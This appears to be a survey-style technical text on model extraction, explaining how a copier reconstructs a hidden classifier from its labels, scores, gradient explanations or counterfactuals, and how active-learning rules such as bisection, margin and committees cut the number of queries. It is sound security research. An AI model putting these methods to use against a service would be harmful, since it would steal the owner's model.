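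Rounding also turns each equation into a range whose width depends on the score. A reported score of 0.50 means the weighted sum lies between −0.02 and 0.02. A reported 0.80 puts it between 1.36 and 1.42, and a reported 0.99 puts it between 4.18 and 5.29. If the service returns 1.00, the copier learns only that the sum is at least 5.29. Rounded scores are therefore most useful close to the boundary, and a copier that sends random inputs to a very confident target may receive answers hardly more informative than labels.

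### Explanations

Some services explain their decisions, and an explanation can reveal far more than a score. The most revealing explanation is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which lists how fast the output changes as each feature increases. For a linear model, the gradient of the weighted sum is the list of all d weights, so one answer reveals them all. The copier can then calculate the constant from one score. If the service gives the gradient of the score s instead, the copier divides it by s(1 − s) to get the weights.

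Gradients also expose networks with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The output's gradient is the sum of the contributions of the neurons that are switched on, so it stays constant until the input crosses a point where a neuron switches on or off. The gradient then jumps by that neuron's input weights times its outgoing weight. A copier that finds these jumps can recover the neurons one by one. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gave an algorithm for such networks whose number of gradient queries does not depend on the number of input features. According to *SoK*, for d input features and h neurons, a number of gradient queries proportional to h log h is enough under an independence assumption, while the number of label queries must be at least proportional to d × h. For 784 pixels and 100 neurons, that is hundreds of gradient queries against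 tens of thousands of label queries, ignoring constant factors.

Milli and colleagues also found that gradients reduce the number of queries needed. Their copy of a network that reads handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. Harder images need many more queries. *SoK* describes MEGEX, a method by Miura and colleagues that copies an image classifier without any real images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gradients reduced the queries needed for 81% accuracy from 20 million to 2.5 million, though few copiers could send even that many unnoticed. Services often smooth or average gradients before showing them, and MEGEX gained less from processed gradients on CIFAR-10 than on simpler images.

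Other explanations rate the importance of each feature. LIME does this by fitting a simple model around one input, and SHAP by dividing the prediction among the features. These ratings mainly help the copier decide what to ask next, since changing an important feature is more likely to move an input across the boundary. In one study that *SoK* reviews, 100 queries with these ratings were enough to closely copy a logistic regression on breast cancer data, but ratings of single pixels did not help with images. In another, copiers trained surrogates to reproduce both the predictions and the importance maps of image classifiers. The surrogates' accuracy rose by about 1.3 and 1.5 points on two easy image datasets and by 9.3 and 7.5 points on two harder ones.

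*SoK* warns against comparing these figures across studies, because many studies change the surrogate's design or the choice of queries when they add explanations. Query counts can also mislead, because a service that computes a LIME or SHAP explanation may run the target many times to answer a single request.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is the nearest input with the opposite label. A bank might use one to tell a rejected applicant that $10,000 more income would have been enough. A counterfactual locates a point on the decision boundary, which a label alone does not.

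One counterfactual can reveal the entire boundary of a linear target. Suppose the target answers "yes" when 2x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> is at least 3, and the copier asks about (0, 0). With straight-line distance, the counterfactual is the nearest point on the boundary, (1.2, −0.6). The shortest route to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the step to the counterfactual points in the direction of the weights, 2 to −1. Putting the counterfactual into 2x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> gives the threshold, 3. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works in any number of dimensions. A label for any point off the boundary shows which side is "yes".

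The result depends on how the service measures distance. If it keeps the largest change to any single feature as small as possible, the counterfactual of (0, 0) is (1, −1), but a target with the rule "x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> is at least 2" would give the same answer. The copier learns one point on the boundary and the signs of the weights, but not their sizes. Otto and colleagues show that d + 1 counterfactuals are generally enough in this case, the same number of queries the copier needs when the service returns scores. Some services return robust counterfactuals, which lie a safe distance beyond the boundary so that a small change doesn't undo them. Copying from these takes twice as many queries, if the copier knows the safe distance. Even exact counterfactuals don't reveal the scale of the scores, because they depend only on the boundary.

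Real services may offer counterfactuals only to people they reject, which can mislead a surrogate. Suppose a bank approves incomes from $50,000. It rejects an applicant with $30,000 and gives $50,000 as the counterfactual. A surrogate trained on these two examples, one "no" and one "yes", may put its boundary halfway between them at $40,000 and approve people the bank would reject. *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) describes this kind of shift. One remedy is to ask for the counterfactual of the counterfactual, which lies just below $50,000, so that the boundary has to fall between two close points. This doesn't work if the bank never explains approvals. Another remedy is to change the loss so that training treats a counterfactual differently from an ordinary "yes".

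For nonlinear targets, counterfactuals mostly serve as extra training examples near the boundary. Aïvodji and colleagues, whose work *SoK* reviews, copied classifiers of census data with about 93% fidelity from 1,000 queries, knowing only how each feature was distributed on its own. Decision trees are easier to copy. Khouna and colleagues recovered them exactly from counterfactuals, often with far fewer queries than the method of Tramèr and colleagues needs.

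### Labels and counterfactuals compared

In *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, Gaikwad (2026) measured the difference on seven two-class tasks: one income prediction task, two image tasks and four text classification tasks. Every target and surrogate was a logistic regression. One copier sent random inputs and received only labels. Another sent random inputs and received each label with the straight-line counterfactual. On the income task, ACSIncome, which has 68 features, a third copier used ActiveThief, a published method that receives only labels but picks the inputs its surrogate is least certain about. The table shows the share of held-out inputs on which surrogate and target disagreed, averaged over 20 runs.

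| Queries | Random inputs, labels | ActiveThief, labels | Random inputs, labels and counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.2% | 36.9% | 12.4% |
| 50 | 19.2% | 18.5% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.006% |

Across the seven tasks, counterfactuals cut the number of queries needed for 98% agreement by a factor of about 5 (sports news, and telling handwritten 1s from 7s) to 200 (film review sentiment and toxic comments). The factor of 200 comes from a comparison with random labels, although the paper's abstract presents it as an advantage over a published label-only method. The paper tested that method, ActiveThief, only on the income task, where the counterfactual copier's disagreement was three to six times lower at 200 and 1,000 queries.

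These figures also understate how much information the counterfactuals contained. The targets were linear and the counterfactuals exact, so a single one would have revealed the whole boundary, by the argument of Otto and colleagues. Gaikwad's copier used each counterfactual only as a labelled example for ordinary training, and after 1,000 of them it still disagreed with the target on one input in a thousand. With exact scores, 69 queries would have been enough to recover the income classifier. The experiment therefore measures how much a standard training procedure gains from richer answers, which may be the more realistic test when the copier doesn't know what kind of model the target is.

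The two label-only columns differ only because the copiers sent different inputs. Both received the same kind of answer, at most one bit per query. At 50 queries they did about equally well, but ActiveThief's disagreement was a quarter of the random copier's by 1,000 queries and about a twenty-fifth by 5,000.

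## How active learning chooses the next query

ActiveThief uses active learning, in which the learner picks the inputs it wants labelled. Researchers developed active learning mainly to reduce the amount of human labelling needed. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) cites an estimate that marking each sound in a speech recording can take 400 times as long as the recording itself. A copier who pays for each query also has reason to choose inputs carefully.

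Most methods follow the same loop:

1. Send a few inputs, usually random ones, and record the answers.
2. Fit a surrogate to all the answers so far.
3. Rank the possible next inputs by how much their answers are likely to teach.
4. Send the best one, add the answer to the record and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when the budget runs out or the surrogate has stopped changing.

Step 3 uses only the surrogate, so the copier can rank a million inputs without sending any queries. Step 5 is harder, because the copier can't measure how far the surrogate is from a target it doesn't know. Chandrasekaran and colleagues knew their targets, so they could stop at a chosen error. They also tried stopping once the surrogate had been stable for several rounds, and got similar errors with a similar number of queries.

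Settles illustrates the gain from active learning with 400 points drawn from two overlapping clouds, one for each class. A logistic regression reached 70% accuracy when trained on 30 labeled points chosen at random, and 90% when the 30 points were chosen near its own boundary. The gain was smaller on a real task, sorting newsgroup messages into baseball and hockey, where 30 labels gave 81% accuracy with active learning and 73% with random choice.

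### Finding a threshold

Suppose the target takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" when it exceeds a hidden threshold, say 0.637. A copier who sends random numbers can set the surrogate's threshold to the smallest number that got a yes. That estimate is more than 0.001 too high only if no random number landed within 0.001 above the true threshold. With n numbers, the probability of that is 0.999<sup>n</sup>, which drops to 5% at n = 2,995, so the copier needs about 3,000 labels to be 95% sure of coming within 0.001.

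Bisection can locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001 using ten queries. The copier queries 0.5 and gets a no, so the threshold is at least 0.5. It then queries 0.75 and gets a yes, and 0.625 and gets a no, so the threshold lies between 0.625 and 0.75. Each answer halves the interval, so after ten answers its width is 1/1,024.

A copier learns nothing from most random queries. After 1,000 of them, the largest input labeled no and the smallest labeled yes are typically about 0.002 apart, so only about one in 500 further random queries falls between them. The copier can already predict the answers to the rest. A bisection query always falls in the middle of the uncertain interval, where yes and no are equally likely, so its answer provides a full bit of information.

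### Halving the version space

The version space is the set of candidate models that agree with every answer so far. For the threshold it is an interval, but the idea works for any family of models. Any query divides the remaining candidates into those that would answer "yes" and those that would answer "no", and the target's answer eliminates one group.

With 100 equally likely candidates, a query that splits them 50–50 eliminates 50 whatever the answer. A query that splits them 90–10 eliminates 10 with probability 0.9 and 90 with probability 0.1, or 18 on average. If a candidates label the query "yes" and b label it "no", the query eliminates 2ab/(a + b) on average, which for a fixed total is largest when a = b. A copier that could always find an even split would identify one of N candidates with about log<sub>2</sub> N queries, the minimum the counting argument allows.

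Most model families contain infinitely many models, but they can label a given stock of inputs in a limited number of ways. Thresholds, for example, can label 1,000 different numbers in 1,001 ways, because the labels depend only on where the noes end and the yeses begin. Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, treats each labelling as one candidate and studies the rule of always sending the input that splits the remaining candidates most evenly. He proved that, if all N candidates are equally likely, this rule needs on average at most 4 ln N times as many queries as the best possible strategy.

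The guarantee is weak. For the 1,001 thresholds, 4 ln N is about 27.6, so under the guarantee the rule could need about 276 queries where the best strategy needs ten. The rule is bisection in this case, so it also needs ten. On other problems it can need more queries than the best strategy, because it looks only one query ahead. A query that eliminates few candidates may be worth making if it leads to a group in which every later query halves what is left.

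Sometimes no first query splits the candidates evenly. Wang and Dughmi (2026) construct such families in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*. In one, each candidate is a single leaf on one of ten trees with 1,024 leaves each, which makes 10,240 candidates. The copier has to find the right tree first, and each question about a tree rules out only about a tenth of the candidates. Ten more questions then give the binary digits of the leaf's number. The whole search takes at most 20 questions, compared with the counting minimum of 14. So a finite family can be quick to search even when its first questions rule out few candidates. But Wang and Dughmi conjecture that for any infinite family a copier can learn this fast, some fixed number of queries is always enough to halve the version space.

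### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin, with its weights w scaled to length 1, answers "yes" to x when w·x is at least zero. With two features, w is a point on a circle, and the version space is an arc of that circle.

Suppose earlier answers show that w points somewhere between 0° and 90°. The copier sends x = (−1, 1), which is at a right angle to the 45° direction. The sum w·x is positive if w points above 45° and negative if it points below, so the answer halves the range. If the answer is yes, the copier next sends an input at a right angle to 67.5°, and so on. Each query lies on the decision boundary of the candidate w in the middle of the remaining range. This is the reasoning behind most practical rules, in which the copier sends inputs near the surrogate's boundary.

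With more features, the version space is a many-sided patch on a sphere, and each answer adds another side. Finding a query that halves its area exactly is usually too much computation. Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2015), in *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis*, replace the patch with the largest ellipsoid that fits all the answers. The ellipsoid has a centre μ and a matrix S that describes the length and direction of its axes. If y<sub>i</sub> is +1 for a yes and −1 for a no, every point of the ellipsoid agrees with the answer to x<sub>i</sub> exactly when

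y<sub>i</sub> (μ·x<sub>i</sub>) ≥ ‖S x<sub>i</sub>‖

The left side measures how far the centre is on the correct side of the cut, and the right side measures how far the ellipsoid extends towards the cut. Finding the largest ellipsoid under these conditions is a convex problem, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. A simplified version that keeps the ellipsoid's axes parallel to the features took two seconds with 100 features and 1,000 answers.

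Any query x at a right angle to the ellipsoid's centre, μ, splits the ellipsoid exactly in half. Each candidate w has a mirror image, 2μ − w, on the other side of the centre. Since x·μ = 0, the sums for the pair are x·w and −x·w, so one candidate gives the label "yes" and the other "no".

Queries that halve the region's volume can still leave very different candidates in it. If the region is 1 long and 0.01 wide, halving its width ten times reduces its area by a factor of 1,024, but the candidates at its two ends are still 1 apart, and the surrogate could be almost as wrong as before. Halving its length seven times instead leaves no two candidates more than about 0.013 apart. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore choose the query at a right angle to μ that lies along the ellipsoid's longest remaining axis.

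They tested this on random targets with 25, 50 and 75 features. The distance between the surrogate's weights and the target's fell roughly as e<sup>−m/2d</sup> after m queries with d features. Solving for m gives

m ≈ 2d ln(1/error)

For 25 features and an error of 0.0001, the formula gives about 460 queries. They based the formula on measurements and did not prove it, but no label-only method can improve on d log(1/error) queries by more than a constant factor. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used the same algorithm for the 900-query copy described earlier.

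One competing method in these tests queried a random input at a right angle to the current surrogate's weights. It also aimed at the boundary but ignored the shape of the version space, and its progress slowed. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues say their method needs less than 3% as many queries as this one for 25 features and an error of 0.0001. The competing method would then need more than 15,000 queries, but their runs stopped at 1,000, so the 3% figure must be an extrapolation. The tests also favoured the new method, because every target was exactly linear, passed through the origin and never gave a wrong answer.

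### Uncertainty and margin

For neural networks and many other models, nobody can compute the version space, so practical rules estimate the value of a query in cheaper ways. The simplest is uncertainty sampling, which sends the input whose label the current surrogate predicts least confidently. If p<sub>1</sub> is the surrogate's highest score for an input and p<sub>2</sub> its second highest, the copier can choose the input with

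- the largest 1 − p<sub>1</sub> (least confidence),
- the smallest p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub> (margin), or
- the largest −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub> (entropy).

The table applies them to three photographs that the copier might send next.

| Photograph | Fox | Dog | Cat | 1 − p<sub>1</sub> | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 |
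| B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 1.54 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.57 |

Margin picks A, where the surrogate can hardly separate fox from dog. Least confidence and entropy pick B, where all three classes are possible. With only two classes, the three rules always agree and pick the input whose score is closest to 0.5. Settles reports that comparisons of the rules gave mixed results, but suggests margin or least confidence for reducing wrong labels and entropy for getting good probabilities. Since fidelity measures how often the labels match, a copier would normally use margin.

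For a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, the equivalent rule is to send the input closest to the boundary. Tong and Koller (2001), in *Support Vector Machine Active Learning with Applications to Text Classification*, justified this by arguing that the machine's weights lie near the middle of the version space, so the label of an input on the machine's boundary rules out roughly half of the remaining candidate classifiers.

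Chandrasekaran and colleagues used this rule to copy support vector machines with curved boundaries. In each round they generated random inputs, sent the target the one closest to the surrogate's boundary and refitted the surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues had searched for the target's boundary by bisection, which uses a query at every step. On four data sets, the newer method used 48 to 1,001 queries, compared with 901 to 11,301 for the older one. But on three of the four, its copies were 3 to 4 points less accurate, so part of the reduction came from stopping at a worse copy.

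Uncertainty sampling works only if the surrogate is uncertain about the right inputs. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta gives an example in which it fails no matter how many labels the copier requests. The inputs lie on a line in four groups. From left to right, the groups hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data. The labels are all "no" in the first group, all "yes" in the second, half "no" and half "yes" in the third, and all "yes" in the fourth.

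The surrogate is a single threshold. A few random labels will probably all come from the two large groups, so the first threshold falls somewhere in the middle, where the nearest inputs belong to the third group. Every later query also comes from that group, so the threshold settles inside it and mislabels the whole second group, 5% of the data. A threshold to the left of the second group would mislabel only 2.5%. The copier never discovers this error because the surrogate confidently labels the second group "no", so the rule never queries it. This failure happens only because no single threshold fits all the target's answers.

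### Committees

A committee shows more clearly what the answers leave undecided. In query by committee, the copier trains several surrogates on the same answers, for example on different random samples of them, and sends the input on which they disagree most. If C surrogates vote and V<sub>i</sub> of them choose class i, one measure of disagreement is the vote entropy, −Σ (V<sub>i</sub>/C) log<sub>2</sub>(V<sub>i</sub>/C). With five surrogates, a 3–2 vote scores 0.97, a 4–1 vote 0.72 and a unanimous vote 0. The committee is a small sample of the version space, so an evenly divided vote suggests that the answer would rule out about half of that space.

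Votes ignore confidence, so another method compares each member's scores with the committee's average. It measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose two surrogates give an input a 0.9 and a 0.1 chance of being a fox. Their average is 0.5, each differs from it by 0.53 bits, and the label would show that one of them was badly wrong. If both had given 0.5, the average would be the same but the divergence would be zero. Uncertainty sampling applied to the average would score both cases the same.

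A committee of two or three surrogates has often been enough in practice, according to Settles. However, surrogates of the same design, trained on nearly the same answers, may share a mistake and agree on the wrong label. A committee may also use its queries on strange inputs that its members disagree about but few customers would ever send.

### Expected change

Another approach is to ask which answer would change the surrogate most. The length of the loss's gradient indicates the size of that change. The copier doesn't know the label yet, so it averages over the possible labels, weighted by the surrogate's own scores:

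Σ<sub>y</sub> P(y | x) ‖gradient of the loss on (x, y)‖

For a logistic regression without a constant term, the expected gradient length is 2s(1 − s)‖x‖, where s is the surrogate's score for x. The gradient has length (1 − s)‖x‖ if the label is "yes" and s‖x‖ if it is "no", and the expectation weights these lengths by s and 1 − s.

The first part, 2s(1 − s), is largest at s = 0.5, as in uncertainty sampling. The second part, the length of x, can outweigh it. An input of length 1 with a score of 0.5 has a product of 0.5, while an input of length 5 with a score of 0.9 has a product of 0.9, so the copier would query the second input even though it can already predict that label fairly well. If income is recorded in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, the copier may query rich applicants first, whatever their scores. Scaling the features to similar ranges largely prevents this.

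A more direct rule estimates how much each answer would reduce the surrogate's errors on all other inputs. This requires refitting the surrogate for every candidate input and every possible label, so choosing one query from 10,000 candidates with two classes takes 20,000 refits.

### Coverage and density

The rules so far score each input separately, which becomes a problem when the copier sends a batch. The 100 most uncertain photographs may be nearly identical pictures of the same blurry animal, and after the first answer the copier learns almost nothing from the other 99. Settles cites a study in which applying standard rules to batches this way often did much worse than choosing inputs at random.

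Copiers can avoid this by spreading out the batch. One way is to group the uncertain inputs into clusters and send one from each. Another ignores uncertainty and sends whichever input lies farthest from everything already chosen:

x = argmax<sub>x</sub> min<sub>z</sub> ‖x − z‖

where z runs over the inputs already chosen. If the copier has sent 0 and 1 and can still send 0.48, 0.5 or 0.9, it sends 0.5 first. Then 0.48 is only 0.02 from a chosen input and 0.9 is 0.1 from one, so it sends 0.9. This works if inputs that are close together usually have the same label, which depends on how the copier measures distance. It also spends queries in regions where the label is already obvious, and the farthest input is often an outlier.

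Density weighting makes a copier less likely to query outliers by multiplying each input's uncertainty by its average similarity to the other inputs, raised to a power β that the copier chooses. With β = 1, an odd input with uncertainty 0.50 and average similarity 0.1 scores 0.05, while a typical one with uncertainty 0.40 and similarity 0.6 scores 0.24. However, the copier may neglect rare kinds of input, even if the target treats them differently.

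### Importance weights

All these rules leave the copier with answers mostly from difficult inputs. A surrogate that does badly on these inputs may still agree with the target on most ordinary ones, and the reverse is also possible. Importance weighting corrects for this uneven selection. The copier assigns each input a probability p, sends it with that probability, and weights the answer by 1/p.

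Suppose the copier has 1,000 customer inputs, 100 near the surrogate's boundary and 900 far from it. It sends all 100 near inputs and each far input with probability 0.1, so it expects to send 190. The surrogate disagrees with the target on 20 of the near inputs and 90 of the far ones, or 11% of the total. Among the 190 answers, the copier will see about 20 + 9 = 29 disagreements, or 15%. Counting each of the 9 far disagreements ten times, to offset the 0.1 probability, gives 20 + 90 = 110 out of 1,000, the correct 11%.

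*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* writes the estimate for a model h as

(1/n) Σ (Q<sub>i</sub>/P<sub>i</sub>) · [h(x<sub>i</sub>) ≠ y<sub>i</sub>]

where P<sub>i</sub> is the probability of sending input i, Q<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the copier sent it and 0 otherwise, and the bracket is 1 when h gives the wrong label. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) shows that the estimate is correct on average, since Q<sub>i</sub> equals 1 with probability P<sub>i</sub> and so Q<sub>i</sub>/P<sub>i</sub> averages 1.

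The probability of sending an input must never be zero, or no weight can make up for the missing answers. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because an input that the copier had a 1% chance of sending counts 100 times, and a single disagreement on it can distort the whole estimate. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out this extra variance. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) sets the probabilities to limit it.

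In the version that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used, the copier compares the model that best fits the earlier answers with the best-fitting model that would label the new input differently. If the two fit almost equally well, the copier always sends the input to the hidden classifier. Otherwise, the worse the second model fits, the less likely the copier is to send the input.

They copied decision trees this way using only labels. Copying a tree trained on census records took 244,188 queries, against 18,323 for the method of Tramèr and colleagues, which uses the identity of the leaf each input reaches. The copy's accuracy was 80.2%, close to the target's 81.2%. On the steak survey, copying took only 1,334 queries, but the copy's accuracy was 73.1% and the target's was 52.1%. Because their accuracies differ by 21 points, the two models must disagree on at least 21% of the inputs, so the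 copy did not match the target closely even though it was more accurate.

### Where the queries come from

The rules above rank inputs, but the copier also needs a source of inputs. Researchers distinguish three settings. In stream-based selection, inputs arrive one at a time, and the copier immediately decides whether to send each one. In pool-based selection, the copier has a stock of unlabelled inputs and sends the highest-ranked ones. In query synthesis, also called learning with membership queries, the copier can construct any input.

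The table compares them on the threshold problem. It gives the number of queries each needs to come within 0.001 of the threshold, with 95% confidence in the first three rows and certainty in the last.

| Setting | Unlabelled inputs needed | Queries sent |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| Stream | 2,995 | about 16 |
| Pool | 2,995 | 12 |
| Synthesis | none | 10 |

The stream copier in the table sends an input only if models in the version space disagree about its label, which here means that the input lies between the largest input labelled no and the smallest labelled yes. It can skip the rest because the earlier answers already determine their labels. Dasgupta describes a way to check for disagreement without computing the version space. The copier adds the new input to its record with the label "yes" and tries to fit a model, then repeats this with the label "no" instead.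 If both attempts succeed, the earlier answers don't settle the label and the copier sends the input. This requires a training method that always finds a consistent model when one exists, and a target that belongs to the family.

A learner that queries from a pool can't locate the threshold more precisely than the gaps between the pool's inputs allow. Reducing the error to 0.0001 takes a pool of almost 30,000 inputs, although the number of queries only rises from 12 to 15. Synthesis reaches the same error with 14 queries and no pool. Wang and Dughmi show that the difference is much larger for some families, including straight boundaries in a plane.

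Synthesis had a poor reputation when people supplied the labels. Settles describes an experiment from the early 1990s in which Kevin Lang and Eric Baum used synthesis to train a network on handwritten characters. Many of the generated images were mixtures of characters that the human labellers couldn't recognise. Synthesis has worked better when the labels come from laboratory experiments. A "robot scientist" designed its own experiments on yeast mutants, and the materials cost a hundredth as much as they would have for randomly generated experiments.

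A hidden classifier labels any input in the right format, recognisable or not, so copiers avoid Lang and Baum's problem. But synthesised inputs don't show which inputs customers send. Wang and Dughmi note that a learner with no information about the distribution of real inputs can fail completely, because all the inputs that matter might lie in a region it never queried. A copier who wants high fidelity on real inputs therefore still needs some real inputs, or at least knowledge of what they look like.

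### Extraction as query synthesis

Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that extraction from labels is active learning by query synthesis. They describe an active learner by its source of inputs, its rule for choosing among them and its rule for stopping. They then define extraction as an experiment in which the owner's server holds a target f* from a family of models F, such as all linear classifiers with 64 features. Err measures how far a model is from the target.

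1. The copier receives a description of F and sends the server up to q inputs of its choice. For each input x, the server returns the label f*(x).
2. The copier outputs a surrogate g. It succeeds if Err(g) ≤ ε.

A copier carries out an *ε-extraction* of complexity q and confidence γ if, for every target f* in F, it uses at most q queries and produces a copy with error Err of at most ε, with probability at least γ. For the threshold classifier, where Err is the distance between the true and copied thresholds, bisection achieves a 0.001-extraction with complexity 10 and confidence 1, while querying random points requires complexity 2,995 for confidence 0.95.

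A copier can use an active learning algorithm to extract the server's classifier. Suppose a synthesis algorithm learns any member of F to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, using q queries. The copier can run this algorithm, send its queries to the server and use the answers as labels. The result is an ε-extraction of complexity q and confidence 1 − δ.

Any advance in query synthesis is therefore also a method of extraction. Chandrasekaran and colleagues apply this observation to Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour's algorithm for learning decision trees on bit strings. The algorithm uses only labels, and its number of queries grows only polynomially with string length, tree size and 1/ε.

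The argument assumes that the server returns only labels, so a lower limit on the number of queries needed to learn from labels does not protect a service that also returns scores. The argument also depends on the choice of Err. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that the geometric error they used for linear classifiers often has no direct relation to the share of inputs on which two models differ. If most of the customers' inputs lie close to the boundary, a surrogate with a tiny geometric error can still mislabel many of them.

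The main caveat is that the copier must know the family F, because the definition guarantees success only for targets in F. An owner doesn't have to reveal whether the hidden model is a logistic regression, a decision tree or a neural network. A copier that fits a straight boundary to a decision tree's answers may keep requesting labels around the wrong threshold, as the copier did in Dasgupta's four-group example. Those labels may also be little help in fitting another kind of model later, because the copier chose them to refine a boundary that the target doesn't have.

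In principle, the copier needs only a few extra labels when it doesn't know which of a few known families the target belongs to. If there are 16 possible families of similar size, there are 16 times as many candidates, which adds at most log<sub>2</sub> 16 = 4 labels to the counting minimum. In practice, the copier can fit a surrogate from each family and keep the one that best predicts new answers. Tramèr and colleagues found the settings of a support vector machine similarly, by building and testing a copy for each possible setting.

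None of this helps if the right family isn't on the list. The copier can instead choose a family flexible enough to approximate almost any target, such as large neural networks. That makes the version space enormous, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that for such models it is very hard to work out how a single query changes it.

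## When choosing queries saves labels and when it does not

For a threshold on a line, choosing the queries reduces the number of labels needed to reach an error of 0.001 from about 3,000 to ten. How much it saves for other classifiers depends on the surrogate's family, the target and the inputs on which error is measured. Theorists measure the saving by comparing how many labels an active learner and a *passive* one, which labels random inputs, need as the allowed error ε shrinks. For a copier, ε is the share of inputs on which surrogate and target disagree, so ε = 0.01 means 99% fidelity.

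### When the family contains the target

The *realisable* case is the simplest. Here some model in the copier's family agrees with the target on every input. For a linear classifier with d features and a boundary through the origin, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to

- d/ε for passive learning, and
- d log(1/ε) for active learning, under assumptions about the inputs.

Both formulas leave out constants and slowly growing factors. The full passive bound that Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote is (d/ε) log(1/ε) + (1/ε) log(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure.

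With 64 features and an error of 0.001, the passive figure d/ε is 64,000 and the active figure d log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) is 638. At an error of 0.0001, they rise to 640,000 and 850.

The active formula holds, for example, when the inputs follow a log-concave distribution, such as the normal distribution or the uniform distribution over a ball. For other distributions, the saving may be smaller or disappear.

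### The disagreement coefficient

The *disagreement coefficient* θ measures how much the copier can narrow its search as the surrogate improves. Take all the models in the family that disagree with the target on at most a share r of the inputs. Some inputs get different labels from different models in this group, and these form the *disagreement region*. The coefficient is the largest value, over all r above ε, of

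(share of inputs in the disagreement region) / r

Suppose the family is thresholds and the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The thresholds that disagree with the target on at most 1% of inputs lie within 0.01 of it on either side. Their disagreement region is 0.02 wide, so θ = 2. Lines through the origin also have θ = 2 if the inputs are spread evenly around a circle. θ grows with the number of features, but if the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, it stays bounded as ε shrinks, as Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021) note in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*.

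To see how θ affects the cost, suppose the copier sends only inputs on which the remaining candidates disagree, and every remaining candidate has an error of at most r. The disagreement region then holds at most a share θr of the inputs. To bring the error down to r/2, the copier needs an error inside the region of

(r/2) / (θr) = 1/(2θ)

By the passive formula, this takes about 2θd random inputs from the region. Getting from an error near 1 down to ε takes log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) such halvings, so the total grows in proportion to

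θ d log(1/ε)

For families other than linear classifiers, d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for thresholds and 2 for intervals.

Gaikwad uses this expression for the number of labels needed to copy a classifier from labels alone. The coefficient θ can be as large as 1/ε, in which case the expression is no better than the passive bound. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives an upper bound on θ for decision trees. Only partial results exist for neural networks, and the thesis *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) lists a fuller investigation as future work.

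### Searching for a rare yes

Suppose the target takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" only inside an interval of width 0.001, and the copier doesn't know where that interval is. Finding a yes can take about 1,000 queries, because 1,000 such intervals fit side by side between 0 and 1 and each query can test only one of them. If the copier tries points 0.001 apart in order and the interval is equally likely to be anywhere, it takes about 500 queries on average.

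Adapting to the answers doesn't help, because every answer before the first yes is a no, and the copier could have listed all its queries in advance.

After the first yes, the left edge lies at most 0.001 below the queried number and the right edge at most 0.001 above it. Ten bisection queries narrow each range to about a millionth, so 20 more queries locate both edges to that precision. A passive learner would need several million labels to do the same.

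The number of queries needed therefore rises in a single jump. A surrogate that always answers "no" has a fidelity of 99.9% without any queries. Doing much better takes up to 1,000 queries, after which 20 more raise the fidelity to 99.9998%. If the target never answers "yes", the constant surrogate is already perfect, but the copier still needs 1,000 queries to find that out.

The models whose error is just above 0.001 include tiny intervals anywhere on the line. Their disagreement region is the whole line, so the disagreement coefficient θ is about 1,000.

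The source for this kind of obstacle is Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005), who expressed the number of labels through the particular target as well as the input distribution and the desired accuracy. For linear classifiers that answer "yes" on a share p of the inputs, this work gives a minimum proportional to

min(1/p, 1/ε) + d log(1/ε)

The first term is the number of labels needed for the search, and the second is the number needed to refine the boundary. No learning method can avoid the search. If a surrogate's error is below p/2, it finds more than half of the target's yeses and wrongly adds fewer than p/2 others, so most of its own yeses are right. Querying inputs that the surrogate labels yes would therefore find a true yes in a few queries. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) proves this link in general. It also shows that the reverse fails,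 since finding one yes can take a single label when learning takes a number proportional to d.

A worst-case minimum for each ε also doesn't show how many labels one particular target needs. Hanneke (2012), in *Activized Learning*, proved that if the labels contain no noise and the VC dimension is finite, any passive method can be converted into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels for every nontrivial target. For the narrow interval, the savings begin once the learner gets its first yes.

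### What a known positive example changes

In the interval problem, a copier who already knows one input labeled yes can skip the search and needs only the 20 queries. Copiers may well have such an input. For example, someone studying a fraud detector may know of a payment it blocked.

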